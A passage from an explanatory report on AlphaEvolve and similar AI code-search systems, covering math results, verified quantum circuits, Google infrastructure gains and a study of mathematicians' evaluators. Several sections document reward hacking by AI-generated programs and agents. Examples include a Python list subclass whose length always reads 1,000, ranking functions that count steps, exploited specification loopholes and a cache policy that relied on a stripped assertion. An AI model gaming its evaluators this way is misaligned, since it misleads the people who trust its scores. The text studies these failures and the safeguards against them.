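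This second check would catch a winner that the fast evaluator had overrated. It could not recover a good gadget that the evaluator had underrated, or help if the whole population had come to exploit one of its errors. The fast evaluator still has to be mostly right for the search to find anything.

The check also covers only the gadget. People wrote the argument that turns the gadget into a theorem, and people have to read it to check it. In their acknowledgments, Nagda and colleagues thank Uri Feige for finding an error in an earlier version of another proof in the paper, one that a person had derived without AlphaEvolve.

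For a related problem about random graphs, they avoided the slow calculation. They needed graphs that have a large cut (a division into two groups with many edges between them) and also meet a technical condition called the Ramanujan property. Each program returned a graph and one cut of it. The evaluator checked the condition, which is quick, and counted the edges in that cut, so the score was a lower bound on the size of the graph's largest cut. For graphs with four edges at each point, AlphaEvolve raised the best fraction of edges in a cut from 7/8 to 113/124. The implications for hardness still depend on an unproven conjecture.

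### Nine Ramsey bounds

The Ramsey number R(r,s) is the smallest n such that every graph with n points contains either r points that are all joined to each other or s points with no edges between them. For example, R(3,3) is 6. A ring of five points contains no triangle, and any three of its points include two that are joined, so this one graph proves that R(3,3) is greater than 5.

Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, a second paper with the same main title, used AlphaEvolve to improve nine lower bounds in this way:

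| | R(3,13) | R(3,18) | R(4,13) | R(4,14) | R(4,15) | R(4,16) | R(4,18) | R(4,19) | R(4,20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bound | 60 | 99 | 138 | 147 | 158 | 170 | 205 | 213 | 234 |
| New bound | 61 | 100 | 139 | 148 | 159 | 174 | 209 | 219 | 237 |

The bound of 61, for instance, comes from a 60-point graph that has no triangle and in which every set of 13 points includes two joined by an edge. The graph is enough to prove the bound, whereas a gadget proves a result only with a further theorem.

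Each evolved program searches for graphs and returns two of them. The first must contain neither forbidden pattern and scores one point per vertex. The evaluator doubles this score if the graph matches the record size and quadruples it if the graph is larger. The second graph can be larger and contain a few forbidden patterns. It receives a bonus of at most 0.5, which is higher when it has fewer forbidden patterns than a random graph would.

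The bonus gives partial credit for near misses, but it is too small to make up for a valid graph that is even one vertex smaller. Georgiev and colleagues described similar proxies, but the small size of this bonus limits how far it can mislead the search.

A graph with 60 points has about 5.2 trillion sets of 13 points. A checker doesn't need to list them all, because it can drop a partial set once two of its points are joined. Nagda and colleagues report that counting the patterns was not a bottleneck at these sizes. Some evolved programs used approximate counts to save time, but the evaluator tests the finished graph. The researchers published the nine graphs, so anyone can check them with their own code.

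Each program seemed to work only for the Ramsey number it was developed for, even when the researchers ran it on others for a reasonably long time. For R(3,3) and R(3,4), AlphaEvolve reproduced known graphs that the language model had memorized.

As with cap sets, this kind of search cannot prove an upper bound. Researchers used formal proof software to prove that R(4,5) is exactly 25.

A fast and exact evaluator also doesn't guarantee success. In the 2025 paper, Nagda and colleagues tried to use AlphaEvolve to find a Hadamard matrix of size 668, a grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check a candidate quickly, but AlphaEvolve didn't find a valid matrix. It also failed to rediscover the known matrix of size 428, even though the construction of that matrix is available online.

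### Quantum circuits that nobody can run

A graph or gadget is small enough to check by calculation, but many proposed quantum circuits need thousands of error-corrected quantum bits, or *logical qubits*. No existing machine has that many, and ordinary computers cannot simulate such circuits. An evaluator can therefore run a candidate circuit only if it is small or specially restricted.

Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, used proof instead. For each problem, researchers at Google wrote a specification in Lean, the proof language also used in the Kakeya work. The specification defines what the circuit must do and how to count its cost, with blanks for the circuit, the cost and the proofs. Agents based on Google's Gemini 4 model then filled in the blanks.

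These agents could edit files in their workspace, so they could have made a proof easier by weakening the theorem. To prevent this, a separate program checked that each submission left the original specification's theorem statements and definitions unchanged and used only permitted axioms.

The search was also less rigid than AlphaEvolve's loop. Several teams of agents worked on each problem, and each researcher chose how to organize them. Teams shared verified solutions and notes on failed approaches through a wiki and, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), held virtual conferences every four hours. On the three scientific applications, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute an average of 61% of the cost reduction to ideas from within a team, 24% to conferences and 15% to the wiki, though they caution that credit is hard to separate.

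For four of the five problems, the cost was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is expensive on error-corrected machines:

| Problem | Baseline cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine calculation | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290 times |
| Energy loss of particles in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
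| Motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The fifth problem was to search a list for marked items, making several queries at once. The new method needs up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries to find all the marked items.

Formal proof contributed little to the largest number in the table. The agents first searched for arcsine circuits built from a restricted set of operations, which an ordinary computer can test in seconds. This search reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than the baseline from a 2018 paper. Lifting the restriction and requiring a Lean proof then lowered the cost by another 11%.

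Anthropic had used the simpler approach in October 2026. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model redesigned circuits for eight tasks while a separate program checked and scored each design. Ordinary computers could test all eight tasks. They can't test the larger scientific simulations in Google's study this way, so a proof is much more valuable there.

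### What Lean did and did not verify

Lean verified that each winning circuit meets its specification and that its cost is no higher than claimed. The proofs cover every input the specification allows. They do not cover the baselines, which the researchers calculated from published estimates and in some cases lowered to account for later improvements. They also don't establish that the specification describes what its authors wanted.

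Agents found loopholes in the specifications. One specification counted Toffoli gates, another resource-intensive operation, in a way that let agents lower the stated resource use without improving the circuit. Researchers and agent teams closed such loopholes by revising the specifications. These cases show that reviewing a specification before a run does not always reveal its flaws, which qualifies the claim by Shirobokov and colleagues that people need to review only the specification beforehand and can then trust any verified solution. If a loophole had gone unnoticed, the proof would still have been valid, but the resource use it established would have been misleading.

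Small choices in a specification can also determine which improvements are possible. In the fusion problem, the circuit had to be correct only for physically possible states of the electrons. The agents made their biggest saving there, by using the rule that at most two electrons can occupy the same grid point. To match the baseline for the light-sensitive molecule, the researchers required correctness for every state, including impossible ones, which rules out such savings. An overly strict specification can make a search miss better circuits, but it doesn't make the results false.

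The specifications also leave out the error-correcting code, the physical layout of the qubits and the routing of information between them, all of which affect the resources needed on a real machine. Even after the reductions, the scientific simulations need far more than researchers expect the first error-corrected quantum computers to have.

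## Data-center scheduling and other Google infrastructure

A scheduling rule for a data center has to work on jobs that nobody has submitted yet, unlike a Ramsey graph, which stays valid forever. AlphaEvolve's evaluators for Google's own infrastructure could therefore only estimate the result Google wanted or measure it on a sample of cases. Novikov and colleagues describe four infrastructure projects, which assigned jobs to machines, split up matrices for Gemini's training, sped up attention code and simplified a chip circuit. Each project had some safeguard besides the score, such as a limit on what the evolved code could affect or a review by engineers.

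### Stranded resources in Borg

Borg, the system that runs Google's data centers, assigns each incoming job to a machine. Each job needs processing power (CPU) and memory. Once a machine runs out of either, it can't accept more jobs, and whatever it has left of the other is *stranded*.

Suppose a machine has 4 CPUs and 64 GB of memory free, and Borg sends it two jobs that each need 2 CPUs and 8 GB. The machine now has no CPUs left and 48 GB of memory that no new job can use. A machine with 4 CPUs and 16 GB free could have taken the same two jobs with nothing left over.

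Data-center scheduling is online bin packing with two sizes per item instead of one. Borg first determines which machines can run a job. A scoring function then rates those machines, and Borg picks the one with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. AlphaEvolve changed only the scoring function, starting from the one already in use. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction", since even a bad function that wastes capacity can't put a job on a machine that is unable to run it.

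### The evolved scoring function

An early version of AlphaEvolve found this function:

```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Despite their names, `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual` are the shares of the machine's free CPU and memory that the job would use up, not the shares that would remain. If c stands for `cpu_residual` and m for `mem_residual`, the score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

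The sum m/c + c/m is 2 when the shares are equal and larger when they differ. Equal shares mean that the job needs CPU and memory in the same proportion as the machine has them free, so the remaining capacity stays as balanced as it was. The terms c and m lower the score of a machine if the job would take up much of its free capacity. These are the scores for a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
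|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The machine with too much memory for this job ranks last. The emptier of the two balanced machines ranks first, which is more surprising because a rule like best fit would choose the fuller one. Novikov and colleagues don't explain why this works better on Google's jobs.

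The function uses only four numbers and has no tuned constants, so it has little room to fit peculiarities of past workloads. An engineer can also see from the code that, as printed, it divides by zero if a job requests no CPU or no memory. A simulator would reveal this only if such a job appeared in its data.

Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network instead of a formula. Novikov and colleagues report that the evolved code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They don't publish figures for the comparison, but the formula is clearly easier to read, since a division by zero would be much harder to spot among thousands of network weights.

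### From the simulator to the fleet

The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that used historical snapshots of jobs and machine capacity. The team then tested the winning function on more recent workloads not used in the search. This was a tougher test than FunSearch's for bin packing, because real workloads can change over time.

The function beat the one in production, and Google rolled it out to its entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the function recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. It had been in production for more than a year when AlphaEvolve was announced in May 2025.

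Measuring on live machines is important because a simulator can be wrong in ways that more simulated data won't reveal. A simulator that replays past jobs doesn't show how people react to a new scheduler. For example, they may submit more work when there is more room. Jobs on the same machine can also slow each other down by competing for resources such as network capacity, which a model of only CPU and memory leaves out.

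Live measurement is also difficult because 0.7% is a small effect. If, for example, the share of stranded resources varied between similar clusters with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, reliably detecting a difference of 0.7 points would take about 130 clusters with the new function and 130 with the old one, by a common rule of thumb (16 × 2² / 0.7²). Novikov and colleagues don't describe how they made their comparison, and Google hasn't published the simulator, workloads or measurements, so outsiders can't confirm the 0.7%.

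Engineers often limit the risk of such a change with a *staged rollout*, which applies it to a few clusters first while similar clusters keep the old version. If a new function wasted 5% of the capacity on 2% of the fleet, the loss would be only 0.1% of the fleet's capacity, and engineers might notice it before the change spread. They could then switch back to the old version, which is called a *rollback*. That should be easy for a scoring function because Borg uses it only when placing a job, although badly placed jobs would stay where they are until they finish or move. Novikov and colleagues mention only the fleet-wide rollout and don't describe either safeguard.

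### Faster training for Gemini

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips built for machine learning. A program called a kernel splits each multiplication into smaller pieces, or tiles, to balance the time spent calculating with the time spent moving data. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations around the multiplication. AlphaEvolve evolved a general rule for choosing the tile size. Writing such a rule by hand is slow, and searching for the best size again whenever the shapes change interrupts engineers' research.

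The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, so the search could not exploit flaws in a simulator. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from people who use the kernel, used half of them in the search and held out the rest for testing. The rule controls only how the kernel splits the matrices, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make the product wrong.

The evolved rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed. Google put it into production, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 4% to 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

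The saving in engineering time is less clear. The white paper reports that the earlier effort took several months, while the announcement Novikov and colleagues published the same week reports that it took weeks. Both report that the new effort took days.

Since Gemini models wrote the rule, Gemini helped speed up its own training. Novikov and colleagues say the gains so far are moderate and the feedback loop takes months. If Google cut training time by another 1% every three months, training the same model would take about 8% less time after two years.

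### Attention code and a chip circuit

The white paper's other two projects changed code that had to keep producing the same results, so the changes had to be checked for correctness as well as speed or size.

Attention is the central calculation in the transformer networks behind most language models, and FlashAttention is a widely used fast implementation of it. Google's compiler translates this code into intermediate forms that are already highly optimized and that people don't normally edit. AlphaEvolve edited these forms directly for a model that runs on graphics processors (GPUs). The evaluator timed each version and compared its output with the original's on random inputs. AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

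Random tests can miss rare errors, so human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues don't report that this code went into production.

For the chip project, AlphaEvolve worked on an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The aim was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computed. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits to remove. (For example, four 8-bit numbers add up to at most 4 × 255 = 1,020, which fits into 10 bits, so a 12-bit result would waste two.)

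Engineers can't alter a circuit after manufacture, so any change had to pass strict verification, and TPU designers confirmed that this one was correct. Novikov and colleagues don't name the verification methods. Hardware engineers commonly use *formal equivalence checking*, in which a program proves that two circuits give the same output for every input. Testing every input is often impossible, because two 32-bit inputs have about 18 quintillion combinations.

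The simplified circuit went into an upcoming TPU, but it may have made little difference to the finished chip, because design tools used later in the process independently found the same simplification. Novikov and colleagues see the benefit as making the improvement earlier, in the source code, and give no figure for the area or power saved.

Proving equivalence automatically is much harder for some other kinds of code. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) call it an unsolved research problem for their programs, which compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Their evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs and, to guard against reward hacking, tested it on random inputs. Some tests encrypted data, computed with it, decrypted the result and compared it with the expected answer. A programmer reviews the best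 program before merging it into the original library.

Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the time for bootstrapping, a key operation in one of the encryption schemes, from 10 to 4 milliseconds. The largest single gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion to 8-bit integers. The values never exceed 255, and the existing 16-bit number format stores every whole number up to 256 exactly. If someone later changed the scheme's settings so that a value reached 257, though, the format would round it to 256 without warning. The evaluator tests only the current settings, but a reviewer can document this limit for future programmers.

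### Processor designs in a simulator

Processor designers test early ideas in simulators because building a chip for each one would be far too expensive. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain et al., 2026) combined AlphaEvolve with ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator, to design cache replacement policies. A cache is a small, fast memory in a processor, and the policy decides which data to remove when the cache is full. The main score was the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle, relative to a simple policy that removes the least recently used data.

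In an early experiment, an evolved policy seemed to beat Mockingjay, the best earlier design, by 3% in one setting and 4% in another. The policy was making writes skip the last cache before main memory, which the ChampSim simulator doesn't support. The only check against this was an assertion, a test in the code that the compiler removes from the simulator's faster build. The team needed that build because simulations are so slow. In it, a write that skipped the cache vanished, so the processor never spent time storing the data. ChampSim replays recorded activity and doesn't check whether the computed results are correct, so it had no other way to detect the problem.

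New policies in this field typically improve on earlier ones by 1% to 3%, so a false gain of 3% or 4% could easily look real. The policy that Gupta and colleagues eventually evolved for the same standard benchmark was only 0.9% better than Mockingjay.

AlphaEvolve achieved a larger improvement on public recordings of Google's own workloads. In two days, it produced a policy that was 8.2% faster than the least-recently-used rule, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. The search and the final test used the same 11 workloads, though the test ran them for longer, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform on other workloads.

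A policy that performs well on one set of workloads can perform poorly on another. Mockingjay led on the standard benchmark but was 9.5% slower than the least-recently-used rule on the Google recordings. In *Agentic Architect* (2026), a policy evolved from Mockingjay also did much worse on Google recordings that the search had not used, but it still beat Mockingjay there by about 1.2%.

ChampSim also doesn't measure how much hardware a design would need. Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ArchAgent v2* when evolving prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need next. They required every candidate to include a function reporting how much storage it uses, and the evaluator rejected designs over the limit. But the proposer wrote this function too, so a candidate could have passed by underreporting its storage. The prompt included a warning against false reports,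 language models judged whether the reports still matched the code, and people checked the final design by hand. On the held-out workloads of a design competition, the final design beat the winning human entry by 0.3%.

### What Google reported a year later

In a progress report from May 2026, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. They also credit it with a 20% reduction in write amplification in Spanner, Google's database. Write amplification is how much data a database writes to storage for each unit of data it is asked to write. Another project led to compiler changes that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. The report gives no measurement method for either figure.

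The report also credits AlphaEvolve with finding better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that previously took months. The claim closely matches the wording in *ArchAgent*, whose result comes from the ChampSim simulator. Although the claim appears in a section on Google's infrastructure, the report doesn't mention any Google chip that uses these policies.

Jeff Dean, a chief scientist at Google, says AlphaEvolve proposed "a circuit design so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. He doesn't identify the circuit. If it is the one in the white paper, that paper had described it much more modestly, as a simple rewrite that other tools also found.

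Google's figures therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 0.7% of fleet resources recovered | Measurements on the live fleet |
| 23% faster kernel, 1% less Gemini training time | Timing on real TPUs, with the rule in production |
| 32% faster attention kernel | Measured execution time, with no reported deployment |
| Better cache policy in two days | Simulation on public recordings |
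| 20% less write amplification, nearly 9% smaller software | Google's statement, with no published method |

Only the cache result uses a simulator and workloads that are available to outsiders. The others have no outside confirmation.

### Commercial release

Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, after a private preview and early access. It runs on the company's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain in their announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, that customers run the evaluator on their own computers, which fetch candidate programs from Google, run and score them, and send back the scores.

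The evaluator must be deterministic, always giving the same program the same score, but it can still be misspecified. The retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand over 28 days. Its evaluator combined accuracy over the first 7 days with accuracy over the full period and strictly penalized forecasts that were too low. After about 200 iterations, the forecasting error had fallen by more than 5%. The penalty depended on how much worse Coolblue considered running out of stock than ordering too much, and a different penalty could have produced a different winning program.

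Other customers report larger gains. FM Logistic cites a 10.4% improvement in warehouse routing, which saves more than 15,000 kilometers of travel a year. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after testing nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, reports that its forecasts improved by more than 22% on key accuracy measures, though this result comes from early tests on benchmark datasets.

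These are the customers' own statements, which Google selected and published without independent checks. The figures can also change between announcements. In May, Google reported a 10% accuracy gain for the advertising company WPP, but in July it reported 5–10%, depending on the use case.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used AlphaEvolve to improve the performance of its software by 15–20%. Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering there, says that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Customers decide whether to require such a review. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius recommend four steps, in which customers define the problem, write a scoring function, let AlphaEvolve optimize the code and deploy the result directly in production, with no separate step for review or a small-scale trial.

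## Eleven mathematicians writing their own evaluators

In a May 2026 study, Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 11 outside mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They usually launched one, watched it for a while and then restarted with a changed setup, often because the search had exploited a loophole. Google Cloud's four-step recipe, by contrast, treats writing the scoring function as a single step, finished before the search begins.

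### What the study can show

The participants were academics in the US and Europe working on problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability. The team picked them through existing collaborations and contacts, gave each a 45-minute introduction and set up a group chat with one another and AlphaEvolve's developers. The findings come from interviews, observation and records of when experiments started and stopped.

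Bäuerle and colleagues were therefore studying their own tool and helping their subjects to use it. One of these colleagues, Adam Zsolt Wagner, also contributed to the mathematics. Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) credit him with "essential contributions" in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, which the study lists among its results. The study also had no comparison group. In *EvoMaestro* (2026), which tested a different interface for steering program evolution, 12 participants each used both the new interface and ShinkaEvolve's existing one. This allowed a comparison, but on set tasks rather than the participants' own research.

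Bäuerle and colleagues report 2,300 experiments in total and a mean of 59, presumably per participant, but 11 participants averaging 59 would have run only about 650. They also call reward hacking a frequent failure but give no rate, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

The geometer Gergely Bérczi, one of the participants, gives more detail in two 2026 papers that the study lists among its results. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* and *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* both describe how he changed his evaluators and why.

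### From a rough request to a long run

Users normally supply the evaluator, but in this study they often supplied only a short description of the problem. A language-model assistant in the interface then drafted the code, including the evaluator. Some participants pasted in detailed problem statements, but most expected to correct the draft as they went. One deliberately didn't think too hard about the request because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guess.

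Participants next did a quick local test, which showed whether the code ran and often produced a picture of the output. They repeated this test many times because it used little computation. They then launched short experiments, and started runs of several days only when the short ones looked sensible. Bäuerle and colleagues plot this pattern for one participant's work on a matrix connectivity problem. Bérczi ran about eleven experiments on his ranking functions, lasting between three hours and two days, and found that revising the scoring and the tests took the most time.

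The assistant also created problems. One participant complained that asking it to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Others ran dozens of similar experiments and lost track of which version of the evaluator each one used. This matters for the results because scores from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same evaluator.

### Partial credit for hyperplanes

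A published exchange between a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team shows that a correct evaluator can still guide the search poorly. The participant wanted to slice all the edges of some object with as few hyperplanes as possible, and the score was the number of hyperplanes. (A hyperplane is the set of points that satisfy one linear equation, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three.) The team member explained that this score was too sparse because, after AlphaEvolve easily found n hyperplanes, or n − 1 with a hint, the score did not show whether a new idea was getting closer to n − 2.

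The study doesn't name the problem, but it sounds like the well-known question of how few hyperplanes can slice every edge of the n-dimensional cube. If the cube's corners have coordinates of +1 and −1, each edge joins two corners that differ in one coordinate. The hyperplane x₁ = 0 slices every edge in the first direction, so n hyperplanes of this kind slice them all. In 1971, Michael Paterson's construction showed that about 5n/6 are enough. *Improved Upper Bounds for Slicing the Hypercube* (Soiffer, Itty and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about 4n/5 by slicing all 5,120 edges of the 10-dimensional cube with eight hyperplanes.

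The participant asked for partial scores, such as 5.1 for a set of six hyperplanes that is close to needing only five. The team member suggested allowing incomplete sets and adding a penalty for every missed edge. The figures that Soiffer and colleagues report for the 10-dimensional cube make it possible to see what different penalties would do. Each score below is the number of hyperplanes plus the penalties, so lower is better:

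| Set of hyperplanes | Edges missed | Score, penalty 0.01 | Score, penalty 0.1 | Score, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, one per direction | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8, complete | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8, near miss | 6 | 8.06 | 8.6 | 14 |
| 7, best found | 32 | 7.32 | 10.2 | 39 |
| 6, best found | 122 | 7.22 | 18.2 | 128 |

With a penalty of 0.01, six hyperplanes that miss 122 edges get the best score, so the search would be rewarded for leaving the problem unsolved. With a penalty of 1, no incomplete set can beat the best complete one, because one extra hyperplane can always slice any given missed edge, and a set that misses m edges can therefore be completed with at most m more. But the near miss now scores worse than the trivial set of ten, so the search is unlikely to build on it. A penalty of 0.1 ranks all five sets sensibly. On these figures, any penalty between about 0.03 and 0.33 would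 do the same, but a user could work out that range only after solving the problem.

The participant also warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. The near miss in the table supports this. The first search by Soiffer and colleagues sliced 99.9% of the edges, then failed to improve for a long time. The breakthrough came from a different search program, written by a language model, and from a pattern in the coefficients that the researchers noticed and imposed by hand. The new program raised the weight of any edge that stayed unsliced for many steps. This weighting is also a form of partial credit, but it is safer in the search program than in the evaluator because it affects where the program searches, not what counts as a solution. The same is true of the loss function that AlphaEvolve evolved for matrix multiplication.

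### A perfect score from one leftover square

Bérczi reports that without partial credit a search tends to stall or exploit loopholes. He usually addressed this by making the true goal outweigh all the other terms in the score. Even so, a secondary measure can look much better than it is.

One of Bérczi's problems concerned Latin squares, n×n grids in which every row and column contains each of n symbols once. Every Latin square has a sign, +1 or −1, and the Alon–Tarsi conjecture states that for even n the two signs are not equally common. Bérczi looked for a rule that pairs almost every square with one of the opposite sign and leaves over a few that all have the same sign. The evaluator mainly scored how often the rule reversed the sign, and also measured the bias of the leftovers, the square of their average sign.

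In the first experiment, the bias was 1 for all five grid sizes. But four of those sizes had only one leftover square, and a single +1 or −1 always gives a bias of 1. The fifth had two leftovers, whose signs would match half the time by chance. These results are therefore almost no evidence for the pattern Bérczi hoped to find. A rule that paired every test square would have left none to measure, which may be why the evolved program included a step, called "sabotage", that keeps the sign unchanged on rare inputs. For the next experiment, Bérczi used 100 test squares of each size.

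### How the programs cheated

One participant told Bäuerle and colleagues that AlphaEvolve had written a new type of list and changed what its length meant. A few lines of Python are enough to do this:

```python
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000
```

Suppose a candidate program for the 3×3 grid puts its four good points into a `Points` object. The loose evaluator loops over the four points, finds no line, and then gets 1,000 when it checks the length. Testing that the output is a list doesn't necessarily help, because Python's usual test, `isinstance`, also accepts types derived from `list`. Copying the points into an ordinary list and counting its entries gives the correct length, four.

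Another participant said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Bérczi saw this in a toy version of a problem in algebraic geometry, where mathematicians simplify a shape by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a quantity calculated from the shape that keeps falling. In the first few runs, some evolved functions used signals that change with time, such as the number of extra pieces ("exceptional divisors") the blow-ups had created, and such a function can fall at every step just by counting the steps.

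Bérczi restricted the inputs and had the evaluator call each function twice on the same input, rejecting the function if the answers differed. This catches randomness and hidden memory, but not a counter supplied as an input. His final ranking functions use the total multiplicity of the exceptional divisors, which partly records the history of the process. He defends this on the grounds that the established algorithms for simpler cases also record past blow-ups this way. The evaluator's code can't determine whether a similar signal is a cheat or a useful ingredient, because that depends on the mathematics.

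### The critique before launch

The AlphaEvolve team had seen many reward hacks during development, so they put the common patterns into a prompt for a *critique agent*, a language model that reviews each setup during the test stage. The agent summarizes the experiment in plain language and comments on possible weaknesses.

In a published example, candidate programs had to build a graph with 30 vertices, no cycles of length three or four, and as many edges as possible. The critique confirmed that the search couldn't edit the final test's code, that the evaluator rejected malformed edges, out-of-range vertices and edges from a vertex to itself before doing any calculation, and that invalid graphs scored badly.

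Bäuerle and colleagues found the critique effective at catching common hacks before launch, and participants said it helped them find flaws sooner. Hacks were still common during the search. The critique had to judge the evaluator before any candidate programs existed, while the search could try thousands of programs and build on any that scored well. A list of known patterns is also less likely to cover flaws specific to one problem, like the gaps between test points that AlphaEvolve exploited in problems from mathematical analysis.

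Another of Bérczi's problems was to rebuild a graph from several copies, each missing a different vertex. He shuffled the vertex numbering in each copy so that programs couldn't match the copies up by number. His early evaluators for this problem compared graphs by a quick "fingerprint" that two different graphs can share. He later switched to exact comparison, at least for the smaller graphs, to prevent programs from exploiting shared fingerprints.

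Bäuerle and colleagues describe their critique agent and similar aids as simple first attempts with limited evidence of effectiveness. They didn't compare experiments with and without the critique. Other systems screen candidate programs for hacks during the search, so the reviewer has an actual program to examine.

### How participants noticed

Participants looked for hacks mostly by checking the score chart and then the objects that the programs built, rather than by reading the programs. A flat line in the chart suggested that something had broken, and very small gains could be rounding error or luck. They preferred to view the objects as pictures, which make many absurd results obvious.

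Some mathematicians added extra metrics as a cross-check. One asked for the best score among candidates with no violations, a metric that would also expose the six-hyperplane set in the table. Others let a run continue after a good result to see whether simpler solutions would appear. The interface also offered language-model summaries of programs, which were vague but helped users decide which programs to examine more closely.

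These checks rely on the user knowing roughly what a reasonable answer looks like, and participants often did. They work less well for small errors. A user who plots a grid would see a hundred copies of one point as a single dot, but could not see from a plot that two circles overlap by a millionth of a unit.

A perfect score could also be misleading without any cheating. Bérczi's evolved ranking function passed all 71 of his test shapes, but GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, then helped him find a shape on which it failed. He added that shape, expanded the test set to 100 and restarted AlphaEvolve from the old function. About four hours later, it had a function that passed all 100. He conjectures that this function works more generally.

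For that last search, he also changed the score so that each solved case earned 2 points and each failing case lost up to 1 point, depending on how badly it failed. Solving one more case was therefore worth more than any improvement on a single failing case, but not always more than improvements on several. For example, a function that solved 97 cases and failed badly on three would score about 191, while one that solved 96 and narrowly failed on four would score about 191.6.

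### Is the goal known in advance?

Bäuerle and colleagues call this process *intentmaking*, meaning discovering, defining and refining an experiment's goal by using the system. Its counterpart, *sensemaking*, is working out what the results mean. They argue that people learn about the problem and AlphaEvolve's behavior at the same time, and that AlphaEvolve is better understood as a scientific instrument that needs adjusting than as an assistant that answers questions.

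The evidence supports part of this claim more strongly than the rest. Throughout the hyperplane exchange, the participant wanted to slice every edge with as few hyperplanes as possible, and only the partial credit was in doubt. The new list type showed that the code failed to measure what its user wanted, but it didn't reveal anything about what that was.

Bérczi changed the mathematical statement he was pursuing after seeing what the search could do. He first required his ranking function to fall at every blow-up, as such functions do in the simpler cases that mathematicians have solved. That proved too strict even for his toy version, so he required only that the best value so far improve at least once every five steps. He also narrowed the problem from a wide mix of shapes, where the best function solved only 14 cases, to one family in four dimensions.

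In both cases, the evaluator was fixed during each run, but the user edited it between runs in response to the results. This is how users fix loopholes, but they are most likely to stop revising when the results look right, so a flaw that produces believable scores can survive every round. A finite object such as a set of hyperplanes can still get an exact second check after the search, but Bérczi's ranking functions can't because the claim covers infinitely many shapes.

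The participants could also restart as often as they liked, because they had no strict limits on computing. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that people with smaller computing budgets might work differently. With fewer runs, users would have fewer chances to find the flaws in their evaluators.

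## Cache policies and GPU code: programs that cheated their evaluators

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve often spotted cheating because they knew roughly what a reasonable answer looked like. Three projects outside Google have documented similar failures in engineering problems, where a false score can be harder to recognize. Researchers on two of these projects found their own faults, but outside readers found the one in Sakana AI's work on GPU code after the company had announced its results.

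### A cache policy that deleted nothing

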